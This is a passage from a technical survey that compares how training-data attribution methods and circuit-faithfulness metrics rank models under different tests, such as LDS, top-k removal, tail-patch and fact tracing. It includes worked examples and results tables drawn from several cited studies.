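Method A does better than Method B on the first test and worse on the second, even though neither test has any noise or estimation error. A's scores are correct for someone who plans to delete one document, and B's are correct for someone who plans to delete every copy, because they add up to the exact effect of removing the pair.

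### How an example's effect depends on the rest of the data

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, put the two kinds of score on a single curve, which gives a training example's average effect when each of the other examples is present with probability t. The curve equals the leave-one-out effect at t = 1 and the Banzhaf value at t = ½. The Banzhaf value comes from voting theory and matches the half-subset weight above. Averaging the curve over all values of t gives the Shapley value, another common measure of a member's contribution to a group.

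For each of the two duplicates, the curve is 1 − t. The effect is 0 with all the data present, 0.01 if random deletion leaves 99% of it, and 0.5 if it leaves half. If the query instead required both examples, the curve would be t. Each example would have a leave-one-out effect of 1, so the sum would predict a drop of 2, but deleting both would cause a drop of only 1. Leave-one-out scores therefore understate the joint effect of examples that can replace each other and overstate the joint effect of examples that have an effect only together.

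When effects really are additive, the curve is flat and all these scores coincide. Heidari and colleagues prove that the reverse problem is unavoidable: any fixed list of scores, once summed, implies a flat curve for every example. No such list can be right about the duplicates both one at a time and in random halves. (A method could escape by computing new scores after each deletion, but LDS as researchers normally run it uses one list throughout.)

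How much this matters in practice depends on how far the curves are from flat. Bae and colleagues tested influence functions on linear models, which they solved exactly for each subset to avoid retraining noise. The predictions correlated highly with the true outputs at every subset size, but the correlation declined as more examples were removed, as we would expect if summing the scores adds error. In their neural-network experiments, the order of the methods was mostly stable across subset sizes, which suggests that interactions between examples were too weak, or too similar in their effect on all the methods, to change it.

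### Predicting subsets without summing scores

LDS evaluates only sums of scores, so a method cannot raise its LDS by identifying two examples as substitutes. To measure how much these sums leave unexplained, we need a predictor that does more than add scores.

Heidari and colleagues built such predictors and compared them with a linear datamodel, which fits one weight per unit of training data to the measured outcomes of retraining on many subsets. They designed a task with a lot of redundancy. A small transformer, trained from scratch on each subset, had to carry out chains of three additions, such as 2 plus 4, then 7, then 3. (The numbers wrap around at 31.) The removable training data consisted of 24 groups of examples. For each chain, two of the three additions appeared only in removable groups, and three interchangeable groups taught each of them. Ideally, then, the model succeeds if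 it has at least one group from each set of three:

[1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)] · [1 − (1 − z₄)(1 − z₅)(1 − z₆)]

where z is 1 if a group is present and 0 if it is absent. Multiplying this out produces terms that involve up to six groups at once, which a predictor limited to pairs or triples cannot represent. The product itself is short, however, and tensor networks take advantage of that. They treat the outcomes of all 2²⁴ possible training sets, about 16.8 million, as entries in one large table, assume that a few simple products can generate the table, and estimate those products from the entries that researchers have measured.

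The table below shows results for predictors fitted to 1,024 subsets. The first error is for unseen random subsets, normalized so that always guessing the average outcome would usually score about 1. The second is for predictions of what happens when all three groups that teach one addition are removed together. The ± values are standard deviations over three training seeds.

| Predictor | Error on random subsets | Error on joint removal |
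|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | 0.669 ± 0.001 | 2.741 ± 0.016 |
| Up to pairs | 0.348 ± 0.001 | 2.125 ± 0.007 |
| Up to triples, all terms | 0.342 ± 0.002 | 3.869 ± 0.019 |
| Up to triples, selected terms | 0.271 ± 0.021 | 6.292 ± 0.057 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.087 ± 0.002 | 1.939 ± 0.258 |
| Tensor network, chain | 0.071 ± 0.006 | 1.395 ± 0.043 |

The linear predictor's error of 0.669 corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.6. Because its weights come directly from retraining outcomes, other methods that sum fixed scores are unlikely to do much better on these subsets. That includes influence functions and TRAK, although Heidari and colleagues did not test either. An LDS of 0.55 would be close to the best possible score on this task, but would indicate large errors on a task with additive effects.

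The table also contains a rank reversal. Both triple-based predictors easily beat the linear one on random subsets, but their errors on joint removal are 41% and 130% larger than the linear predictor's. The learner and data are the same, and the gaps are many times the variation between seeds. Being more flexible than a sum is evidently not enough to predict targeted removals. The likely cause is extrapolation. A random subset contains about 12 of the 24 groups, which form 220 triples, while the joint-removal test compares the full set, with 2,024 triples, to a set of 21 groups, with 1,330. The predictor that uses all terms has 2,325 coefficients fitted to only 1,024 outcomes, so small errors in the coefficients can add up to a large error near the full dataset.

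The advantage of tensor networks was smaller on less contrived tasks. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on subsets of invented facts about sports and music. The linear predictor explained 58% of the variance in held-out outcomes and a single tensor network explained 67%, with standard deviations of 5 and 8 points over 15 data splits. On news classification, the best tensor network only reduced the median error in estimated Banzhaf values from 0.170 to 0.163, and simpler predictors did better at other sample sizes. A sum of scores can be a reasonable approximation for ordinary fine-tuning data, though it fails on data built to be redundant.

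### Average subsets and extreme removals

A top-k removal test differs from LDS even if all effects are additive. Suppose ten of 10,000 training examples each raise the output by 1, and the other 9,990 have normally distributed effects with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Method C scores the ten correctly and gives the rest 0. Method D scores the 9,990 correctly and gives the ten 0.

Over random halves of the data, C's summed scores correlate with the output at about 0.30 and D's at about 0.95, because the many small effects together produce 91% of the variance. Deleting each method's ten highest-scored examples reverses the ranking, since the output falls by 10 for C and only about 3.4 for D. LDS measures accuracy across the whole training set, weighting each example by its contribution to the variance, while a top-k test depends only on which examples are above the cut-off.

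Near-duplicates can widen the difference. A random half usually keeps at least one copy from a group, but a targeted deletion may remove the whole group. Deleting the items a method scores highest will then cause a large change if the method spreads credit over all the copies, and almost none if it picks out a single copy.

On real image data, additive weights can predict the effect of removing many images at once. The *Datamodels* study fitted such weights to the outcomes of training on random halves of CIFAR-10, then used them to predict the effects of deleting between 10 and 1,280 images chosen in several ways, including by influence score, by similarity to the query and by the weights themselves. Predicted and measured outputs had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a collection of satellite photographs. These correlations pool deletions of very different sizes, which makes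 high values easier to reach, but the weights learned from random halves still clearly carried over to targeted deletions. Influence functions and TRAK therefore probably get low LDS values on CIFAR-10 because their individual scores are inaccurate, and the assumption of additivity does not seem to be the main reason.

Bae and colleagues report a possible reversal on CIFAR-10. They tested SOURCE, influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and a method based on the similarity of internal representations, using ResNet-9, a small image classifier. Among versions that use a single trained model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. Among versions that average over 10 models, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. In the top-k removal test, however, SOURCE came first on CIFAR-10.

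For that test, the researchers used 100 test images that five models trained on the full data had all classified correctly. For each image, they tried up to six deletion sizes and retrained with three seeds per size, which took as many as 1,800 training runs per method. The deletions chosen by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than those chosen by the other methods.

Bae and colleagues present both results as charts and do not name the method that overtook SOURCE on LDS. It was most likely TRAK or influence functions, because averaging helped them most. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, averaging raised LDS from 0.08 to 0.26 for TRAK, from 0.30 to 0.45 for influence functions, and from 0.46 to 0.53 for SOURCE.

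If TRAK was the leader, the way it averages could explain the conflict. Its 10 models each trained on a random half of the data, as did the models that LDS uses to measure outputs. SOURCE's models trained on the full dataset, which is closer to a top-k test, where only a small part of the data is missing. Each method would then have done best under conditions close to those in which it computed its scores. Retraining noise is unlikely to explain the LDS order. Vary and colleagues found that the noise for this dataset and network has more than three times the variance of the signal, but with the 20 retrainings per subset that Bae and colleagues used, it would lower every method's expected correlation by the same amount, about 8%.

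The case still does not establish a reversal. With only 100 test images, a misclassification rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, although testing all methods on the same images makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise. The disagreement also appears in only one of the tasks and for the averaged versions of the methods alone.

### Four tests of the same methods

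The *LoRIF* study provides a more systematic comparison. LoRIF and its main competitor, LoGRA, are influence-function methods that store compressed gradients for every training example. LoRIF compresses each gradient further, which leaves room for more detail elsewhere in the calculation. The study compared the two on GPT-2 Small with three retraining tests: LDS, LOO correlation, and deletion of top-ranked examples from a corpus of 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text.

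| Test | LoRIF | LoGRA |
|---|---:|---:|
| LDS | 0.343 ± 0.012 | 0.312 ± 0.012 |
| LOO correlation, averaged over 50 seeds | 0.397 (0.385 to 0.408) | 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) |
| Rise in perplexity, top 128 blocks deleted | 0.874 | 0.896 |
| Rise in perplexity, top 1% deleted | 2.868 | 2.770 |
| Rise in perplexity, top 10% deleted | 7.871 | 7.634 |
| Rise in perplexity, top 25% deleted | 13.108 | 12.713 |

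Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a larger rise means the method found more helpful training data. LoRIF leads on LDS and on LOO correlation, and the 95% intervals do not overlap in either case. It also leads in the three larger deletions but not in the smallest.

That change of order is a tie rather than a reversal, because the 95% interval for the difference between the methods after the 128-block deletion runs from −0.091 to 0.048. The intervals for the 1% and 10% deletions also include zero, and LoRIF has a clear lead only at 25%. The intervals are wide because the researchers used just 10 queries. They got clearer results by deleting the lowest-ranked blocks, the ones that should harm the predictions. These deletions lowered perplexity, and LoRIF's choices lowered it further than the other method's at 1%, 10% and 25%, with intervals that exclude zero.

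The LOO experiment had to use a much smaller training set of 1,024 text sequences, so comparing it with the LDS results on the full corpus does not hold the data fixed. Still, it shows that single removals can be measured well enough to separate two methods if researchers average over enough seeds. The resulting correlations were slightly higher than the LDS values.

The fourth test, tail-patch, requires no retraining. Researchers take the highest-scored training examples for a query, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much the probability of the query text increases. The test adds influence instead of removing it, and like a top-k test, it depends only on the top of the ranking. Even so, LDS and tail-patch scores on GPT-2 Small fell roughly on a straight line across methods and settings. The main exception was RepSim, which ranks training examples by how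 closely their internal representations resemble the query's.

*LoRIF* concludes from this alignment that tail-patch can replace LDS for models too large to retrain repeatedly. This is reasonable for choosing among similar influence-function methods, but riskier for comparing different families of methods. A tail-patch step moves the model along the gradients of the selected examples, and all the methods near the line also use gradients. *LoRIF* suggests that RepSim may deviate from the line because it does not. Tail-patch is also no more sensitive than LDS to redundancy, since one small training step reveals little about what the model would have learned from other examples if the selected ones had been missing.

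Of the four tests, the researchers used only tail-patch to score methods on larger models. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's best setting scored 0.99% and LoGRA's scored 0.55%. With the same projection size as LoGRA, LoRIF scored 0.50%, and its interval overlapped LoGRA's. The order of two methods can therefore depend on how much storage each one gets, so comparisons of metrics also need to hold storage fixed.

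### From training examples to components

Component attribution has the same problem, because adding up exact-patching effects need not predict what happens when many components fail together. Shah and colleagues therefore estimate component scores from joint ablations. Their method, COAR, works as follows for a given input:

1. Choose a random set containing a fixed share α of the model's components.
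2. Ablate the whole set at once and record the model's output.
3. Repeat this for many random sets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were left intact. The weights are the components' scores.

COAR is the counterpart of a linear datamodel, with ablation in place of retraining. Ablation makes it easier to isolate the effect of assuming additivity. Once researchers fix what replaces an ablated component, the same model always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no seed noise. The score from a single ablation also measures that ablation's effect exactly. If sums of these scores become less accurate as more components are removed, interactions must be responsible, including the unusual internal signals that large ablations create.

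A small calculation shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose that either of two components can do a job that adds 1 to the output, and that a third independently adds 0.5. Ablating components one at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.5. Regression on joint ablations, in which each component is ablated with probability α, gives each of the interchangeable components a weight of α, because it matters only when the other is ablated. With r interchangeable components, each would get α raised to the power r − 1. The correlations below compare summed scores with the output under these joint ablations.

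| Share ablated (α) | Single-ablation scores | Joint-ablation regression |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The two kinds of score predict equally well when ablations are rare, because two interchangeable components are almost never removed together. At an ablation rate of 50%, both are removed a quarter of the time, and the single-ablation scores miss all of those cases. In a real network, how steeply the accuracy of these scores declines as ablations become more common depends on how much of the network's behaviour has a backup.

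The regression has an advantage in this comparison because it is fitted to minimize error on the same kind of random ablation that the test uses. Its weights also depend on the ablation share α. Fitted at 10%, it would give each of two interchangeable components a weight of 0.1 and predict a loss of 0.2 when both are removed, although the true loss is 1. A fairer test would fit the scores at one ablation share and evaluate them at another, or on sets of components chosen deliberately rather than at random.

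Circuit evaluation is a hard test of single-ablation scores because it often ablates the great majority of the network and uses those scores to choose what stays. If two interchangeable components each scored 0 when ablated alone, both would be left out of the circuit, which then could not do the job they share.

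## Do practical tasks rank data-attribution methods as retraining tests do?

LOO correlation, LDS and top-k removal compare attribution scores with what happens when researchers retrain the model. Most practical tasks instead compare the scores with labels, such as a list of deliberately mislabeled examples or of passages that state a fact. A method can match these labels without predicting the effects of retraining. Researchers have run both kinds of test on the same methods for fact tracing, and the two kinds ranked some of the methods in opposite orders.

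### Finding mislabelled examples

In the mislabelled-data test, each training example serves as its own query. Its self-influence under an influence function is gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of its own loss. A high value means the model's fit to the example depends heavily on having trained on it, as we would expect if its label contradicts the rest of the data. LDS instead evaluates the scores that connect training examples to separate queries, so the two metrics test different outputs of the same method.

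For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, whose mean is 4, self-influence scores are proportional to the squared distances from the mean, which are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36. The 10 ranks first whether it is a typing error or a correct but unusual measurement. Sorting the numbers by training loss gives the same order, so in this case the test doesn't require an attribution method.

Deng and colleagues included the test in the *dattri* benchmark and scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). They rated each method as similar to random (−), better than random (+) or much better than random (++).

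| Method | LDS, logistic regression | LDS, neural networks | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, neural networks |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| TRAK | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Influence functions (CG, LiSSA) | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Influence functions (Arnoldi) | + | − | ++ | + |
| Representer points | + | − | ++ | + |
| TracIn, Grad-Dot | + | + | ++ | + |
| Grad-Cos | + | + | − | − |

TRAK scores best on neural networks under both metrics, but the metrics rank weaker methods differently. Grad-Cos, which measures the cosine similarity between two gradients, beats the Arnoldi version of influence functions on LDS but loses to it on AUC for mislabel detection. It loses because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1, so every example gets the same self-influence and the ranking is random. This change of order is not a strict reversal, because flipping labels changes the training data, but Grad-Cos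 would fail at this task every time the experiment was repeated. The failure is little evidence about its value on other tasks, since scaling gradients to equal length, which causes the failure, improves results in both toxicity filtering and fact tracing.

### Selecting training data

Data selection tests an attribution method by training a model on the examples the method scores highest and measuring the model's performance. This measures the quality of one chosen set, while LDS measures how well the scores predict outcomes across many random sets.

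*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of data attribution for language models, tests data selection at two stages of training. It includes influence-function methods but not TRAK, and does not compute LDS. For pre-training, the researchers used each method to choose 100,000 of a million web documents by their estimated value for LAMBADA, a word-prediction dataset. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on the chosen documents for 200 steps, starting from a checkpoint at either 10,000 or 30,000 steps, and averaged its accuracy over seven other benchmarks.

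| Selection method | Accuracy from 10,000 steps | Accuracy from 30,000 steps | Relative compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Rep-Sim (similar internal representations) | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Grad-Sim (similar gradients) | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES (small model that predicts influence) | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| EDU (classifier for educational value) | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

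Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by at most about 0.1. BM25, Rep-Sim and Grad-Sim are therefore tied at both checkpoints, although Grad-Sim needs 11 times the compute of BM25. MATES and EDU are tied at the first checkpoint, and EDU leads at the second.

The researchers also tested an idealized version of MATES at the second checkpoint. It skips the prediction and measures how much one training step on each document helps with LAMBADA. This version scored 50.36, still below EDU, which takes no account of the model. The likely reason is that the final score comes from seven different benchmarks, so knowing exactly which documents help with LAMBADA is of limited use. Better reference data might change the ranking without any change in the quality of the attribution.

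The fine-tuning experiment avoids this mismatch by drawing the reference examples from the target benchmark. Each method selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for Llama 3.1 8B. LESS, a version of Grad-Sim that corrects for the optimizer, scored 60.0 on general knowledge, 59.5 on mathematics and 64.2 on logic. Three random selections averaged slightly higher, at 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6. A weighted form of Rep-Sim scored 62.4, 59.6 and 66.9. The random selections differed by as much as 1.5 points, so many of the gaps between methods are too small to be meaningful, but the gradient methods clearly gained nothing from their extra computation.

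Even scores that do well on LDS can select badly. In the earlier example with two duplicates and a third example that adds 0.2, Method B's scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 had a correlation of 0.83 with the output over random subsets. A user who can keep only two examples would keep both duplicates, for an output of 1. Suppose another method gives scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.2. Its correlation is only 0.61, but its top two examples produce an output of 1.2, because its mistake about the second duplicate happens to remove a redundant example.

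Deng and colleagues left data selection out of *dattri*. As evidence that the task is problematic, they cited a study by Wang and colleagues (2024) of Data Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to training examples. The duplicates suggest one reason for caution.

### Filtering toxic examples

To test toxicity filtering, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. Each attribution method scored the training examples by their influence on a small set of held-out unsafe examples. The detection metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if the unsafe conversations rank first. A random ranking would score below 0.01.

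The researchers also deleted the 30 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured its attack success rate, the share of its responses that a language-model judge gave the worst safety rating. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of unsafe data. Wildguard is a safety classifier that classifies each conversation without using the fine-tuned model.

| Deletion chosen by | Average AUPRC | Attack success, ToxicChat | Attack success, XSTest | Attack success, JailbreakBench |
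|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing deleted | – | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Rep-Sim | 0.989 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| LESS | 0.627 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| All unsafe data left out | – | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

Of the three methods, LESS is the worst at detecting unsafe examples, yet deleting the examples it selects produces the safest model on all three datasets. Rep-Sim's detection is nearly perfect, so almost all of the 30 examples it deleted must have been unsafe. If the differences in attack success are real, they must come from which unsafe examples each method selected.

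However, some of the differences are clearly noise. Deleting 30 of the 97 unsafe ToxicChat examples is unlikely to make a model safer than leaving out all 97, and Rep-Sim's deletions probably did not cause the rise in attack success on JailbreakBench from 60% to 74%. The rates are averages over five rounds of responses, which does not reduce the variation between training runs.

The comparison between LESS and Wildguard is more convincing when all the experiments are considered together. LESS led to lower attack success than Wildguard in all nine combinations of model and dataset, which would have a 1 in 512 chance of happening if each comparison were a coin toss. Wildguard was better at detection in seven of the nine. The reversal is therefore probably real, but the individual gaps are unreliable, and Wildguard is a classifier, not an attribution method.

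Detection also depends on which harmless examples the training data contains. When the researchers added safe refusals of toxic requests, the AUPRC of LESS on the 8B model fell from 0.627 to 0.372 and that of Rep-Sim from 0.989 to 0.585. Wildguard's fell only slightly, to 0.817. Refusals may well influence how a model answers toxic requests, but they should make unsafe answers less likely, so a method that measures the direction of influence should not rank them with the unsafe examples. The gradient methods apparently respond to the topic and style that the refusals share with the unsafe examples.

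### Tracing facts to their sources

Fact tracing looks for the training passages that led a language model to state a fact. The usual test checks whether a method's top-ranked passages state that fact. This test suits BM25, a keyword-search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

TRAK's developers tested both methods on about 1.56 million short encyclopedia passages, each annotated with the facts it states. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter language model on the passages and kept only the facts that the model answered correctly after this training but not before. For each fact, each method ranked a list containing the passages annotated with that fact and 300 others. The developers scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average across facts of 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage. A fact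 scores 1 if that passage is first and 0.25 if it is fourth.

They then took 50 of these facts, deleted the 500 passages a method ranked highest for each one, and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining passages. In a third condition, they deleted every passage annotated as stating one of the facts. Accuracy on the 50 facts was 100% before the deletions. The drops below are averages over eight models.

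| Passages chosen by | MRR | Passages deleted | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 0.77 | 18,146 | 10 points |
| TRAK | 0.42 | 17,914 | 34 points |
| Annotations | – | 10,780 | 12 points |

BM25 is far better than TRAK at finding passages that state a fact, but far worse at finding passages whose removal makes the model forget it. This meets the definition of a rank reversal, because both gaps are large and the model, data and implementations are the same. The number of deleted passages cannot explain the reversal, since BM25's deletion set was slightly larger than TRAK's. One remaining difference between the tests is that MRR uses short lists of candidates, while the deletions draw on the whole collection.

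The annotations did little better than BM25. With every passage annotated as stating the facts removed, the model still answered 88% of the questions correctly. Some annotations are probably missing. A passage can also be a cause of an answer without stating it. The model may combine passages, for example by learning from one that the largest pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt. It can also learn from a pattern, since a passage about Bulgarians could help it work out that people from Korea are called Koreans.

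Jiao and colleagues found the same conflict with other methods on a smaller version of the task. The first number in each cell of the table is recall@50, the share of supporting passages that a method places in its top 50. The second is the share of facts that the model still answers correctly after retraining without the method's top 10 passages. A lower share means that the method found more important passages.

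| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 0.780 / 49.3% | 0.858 / 35.7% | 0.866 / 39.3% |
| Rep-Sim | 0.120 / 57.3% | 0.450 / 35.7% | 0.370 / 40.0% |
| LESS | 0.174 / 36.7% | 0.165 / 30.4% | 0.036 / 29.3% |

On the 8B model, LESS finds fewer than 4% of the supporting passages, but deleting what it selects lowers accuracy the most. The validation set has only 285 facts, so each accuracy could be off by at least 3 points, and the gap between LESS and BM25 on Llama 3.2 1B may be due to chance. The other two gaps are 10 and nearly 13 points, and all three are in the same direction as in the TRAK experiment.

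### Changing the facts

BM25's retrieval score depends on wording shared by the query and the supporting passages. To reduce that overlap, Jiao and colleagues built a second task from false facts. They consistently replaced certain answers in half of the relevant training examples, for instance changing Italy to Canada. A model that learned from "Caciocavallo was created in the country of Canada" might then claim that Pietro Ferrero, who died in Italy, died in Canada. The task is to trace this false claim to the altered examples, which are about other people and things.

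BM25's recall@50 dropped to 0.313 on the 8B model, where Grad-Sim scored 0.626, Rep-Sim 0.625, LESS 0.491 and Grad-Dot 0.226. After retraining without each method's top 10 examples per altered entity, the model still gave the false answer in 1.0% of cases for Grad-Sim, 20.2% for Rep-Sim, 23.0% for LESS, 27.3% for BM25 and 32.5% for Grad-Dot. Both measures rank the five methods in the same order (Kendall's tau of 1).

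This agreement is reassuring but limited. Grad-Sim and Rep-Sim tied on recall, but the gap between them after retraining was the largest in the experiment. On Llama 3.2 1B, Rep-Sim had the third-best recall of seven methods and the worst result after retraining. Retrieval was a better guide to influence when methods could no longer rely on shared words, but it still can't replace measuring influence.

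No method did best on every task in *DATE-LM*. EDU and the weighted form of Rep-Sim did best at data selection, Wildguard was usually the best at detecting toxic examples, and Grad-Sim or LESS led most of the tests on altered facts. BM25 came first at retrieving real facts but last, or nearly last, at retrieving altered ones.

### Adding a passage instead of deleting it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied a model too large to retrain repeatedly. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they measured influence with tail-patch, the one-step training test that *LoRIF* also used. For each fact, they took a method's top 10 passages, trained a fresh copy of the finished model on each passage separately, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then averaged the changes over all passages and facts.

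Their own method, TrackStar, compares gradients after adjusting for the typical size of each parameter's gradient, compressing the result, reducing the weight of directions that all the queries share (such as those that come from the wording of the question template), and scaling every gradient to the same length. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model with 5,415 facts, retrieving passages first from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then from the model's full training set of 365 million web passages. Gecko, one of the methods they compared it with, is a neural text-search model.

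| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, training set | Tail-patch, training set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Annotated sentences | – | +0.52% | – | – |

In both collections, BM25 scores higher than TrackStar on retrieval but lower on tail-patch. The retrieval gaps are far larger than the standard error of an MRR, which is at most 0.007 with 5,415 facts. The tail-patch gaps have no error bars, but TrackStar's score is more than twice BM25's in each collection. TrackStar also scores higher on tail-patch than the sentences annotated as stating the facts, which is consistent with the TRAK experiment.

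The *LoRIF* results left open whether tail-patch favours gradient methods by construction. Here, the dot product of the passage and query gradients, corrected only for each parameter's typical gradient size, scored +0.04% on the training set, far below BM25. It tended to retrieve long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Scaling the gradients to equal length raised the score to +1.95%, so a gradient method does not automatically score well.

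The metrics disagree mostly when ranking methods from different families. Chang and colleagues also tested five simpler versions of TrackStar on the Wikipedia sentences. Kendall's tau between MRR and tail-patch is 0.81 across those five plus TrackStar and TRAK, but falls to 0.22 when BM25 and Gecko are added. MRR therefore predicts tail-patch rankings fairly well when all the candidates use gradients, but poorly when some of them search for matching text. The *LoRIF* results show a similar pattern, except for RepSim.

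Many of TrackStar's top passages are relevant without stating the fact. For the model's correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the first passage is about a professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam. That passage may have strengthened an association between the name and Ethiopia. Other top passages are mistakes, such as a podcast announcement for the claim that Cadillac was founded in Detroit. A low MRR therefore reflects both real influence from indirect evidence and errors. The share of indirect evidence may shrink in better models, since TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training.

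In a reproduction of the earlier test with 300 other passages per fact, TRAK had an MRR of 0.401, close to the original result, but its MRR fell to 0.001 when the search covered all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute this drop largely to how TRAK computes gradients for text and to not scaling those gradients to equal length. TRAK beats BM25 at choosing deletions for a small fine-tuned model but loses to it on tail-patch for a large pre-trained one. The model, the data and the test all differ between these two comparisons, so they are not evidence that deletion and tail-patch disagree.

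Tail-patch and LDS could still rank methods differently. A passage may teach the model a fact early in training but have almost no effect when the finished model is trained on it again, because little remains to learn. Tail-patch would then miss the passage's importance. However, tail-patch evaluates the user's own model, whereas LDS depends on other models trained on parts of the data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls it a limitation of LDS that it cannot evaluate attribution for one particular checkpoint.

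An LDS result for TrackStar is available only for a much smaller model. In the GPT-2 comparison where SOURCE scored higher than EK-FAC, Quirke and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.184 ± 0.015 for TrackStar, below EK-FAC's 0.257. They consider this consistent with the compression of TrackStar's gradients. Chang and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so these results show no reversal between the two methods. For models too large to retrain, Quirke and colleagues' software offers retrieval of passages that imply a fact as a proxy for LDS. The tau of 0.81 gives some support for using this proxy to compare gradient methods, but BM25 would rank above all of them on it.

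### Is LDS blind to common concepts?

Some researchers defend retrieval tests by arguing that LDS fails for certain queries. In *Concept-TRAK*, Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) try to identify which training images taught an image generator a particular concept, such as the character Pikachu in a pencil drawing. They object that some concepts appear in more than half of the training images, while the standard LDS protocol, as they describe it, removes the most influential 50% of the data. Many images of the concept would remain, so the model could still draw it, and the measured effect would understate the influence of the deleted images.

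That describes a top-k removal test with a very large k. Standard LDS uses random subsets, as stated a few lines earlier in the same appendix. The objection needs to be restated for random subsets, which makes one part of it stronger and another part fail.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 training images contain the concept. Deleting the 5,000 most influential images could leave as few as 1,000 that contain it. A random half keeps about 3,000, with a standard deviation of 24. If the model can learn the concept from a few hundred images, it will draw the concept about equally well after training on any of these subsets. Differences between the retrained models would then be mostly noise, and every method's LDS would be close to zero.

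LDS is a rank correlation and ignores the size of the effects, so the claim that it understates influence is wrong. A small effect lowers the score only if noise hides it, and as with LOO correlation, such noise produces ties rather than reversals. The problem is also limited to common concepts. If only 20 images contain the concept, a random half of the training set keeps 10 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, a relative variation of 22% instead of 0.8%. LDS may work well in that case, which is probably closer to the copyright disputes that motivate the study.

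For common concepts, a small measured effect may also be correct, as it was for deleting a single duplicate. Crediting all the images that could have taught the concept is a different task.

The second objection, that LDS takes too much compute, is harder to answer. LDS often needs 64 or more retrained models. Park, Lai and colleagues estimate that training even a minimally useful text-to-image model takes about 8 GPU-days, so training 64 would take more than 500.

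Their alternative is to check whether the top 10 images contain the concept. This has the same weakness as MRR in fact tracing, since an image can show a smiling face without having affected how the model draws smiles. An image classifier could get a perfect score without access to the generator. If 60% of the images contain the concept, a random choice scores 0.6 on average. In one of their experiments on face photographs, with scores averaged over 256 generated images per concept, Concept-TRAK and two competing methods all scored 1.00 on every concept, so the test could not rank them.

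Another of their tests more plausibly measures causes. Researchers teach an existing image generator a new concept from a few known images, then test whether each method can find those images among 100,000 others. In an experiment with 48 generated images, TRAK's top 10 results included 4% of the known images, and Concept-TRAK's included 95.5%. The known images certainly caused the model to learn the concept, but they also look like it, so a high score could still come from visual similarity. The test also does not measure what the model would have generated without any one of them.

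## Do measures of circuit quality agree with one another?

A circuit may share many components with a reference circuit, reproduce the model's behaviour, or do the task better than the model does. Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the others. Fact tracing has a similar problem, because finding a passage that states a fact is different from finding one that taught it to the model.

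Even the two standard summaries of faithfulness, CPR and CMD, often seem to conflict. When computed on the same circuits, they can rank methods differently only if some circuit outperforms the full model. Many of the published conflicts arise instead because researchers computed the two numbers on different circuits.

### How MIB scores a method

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, around four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), which uses the "Mary and John" sentences described earlier; adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits; multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"); and grade-school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Some models cannot do some of the tasks, so the main results cover 11 combinations of model and task,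 counting the easy and hard science questions as separate tasks.

Each prompt is paired with a fixed counterfactual input. For IOI, this input replaces the second "John" with a third name. A method scores the model's edges, and the researchers use the scores to build circuits of ten sizes. They run each circuit on the original prompt while all other edges carry signals from the counterfactual input, then compute the faithfulness f. If a method scores components instead of edges, a circuit that includes a component includes all its outgoing edges.

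With k for the share of edges in the circuit, the two summaries are

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

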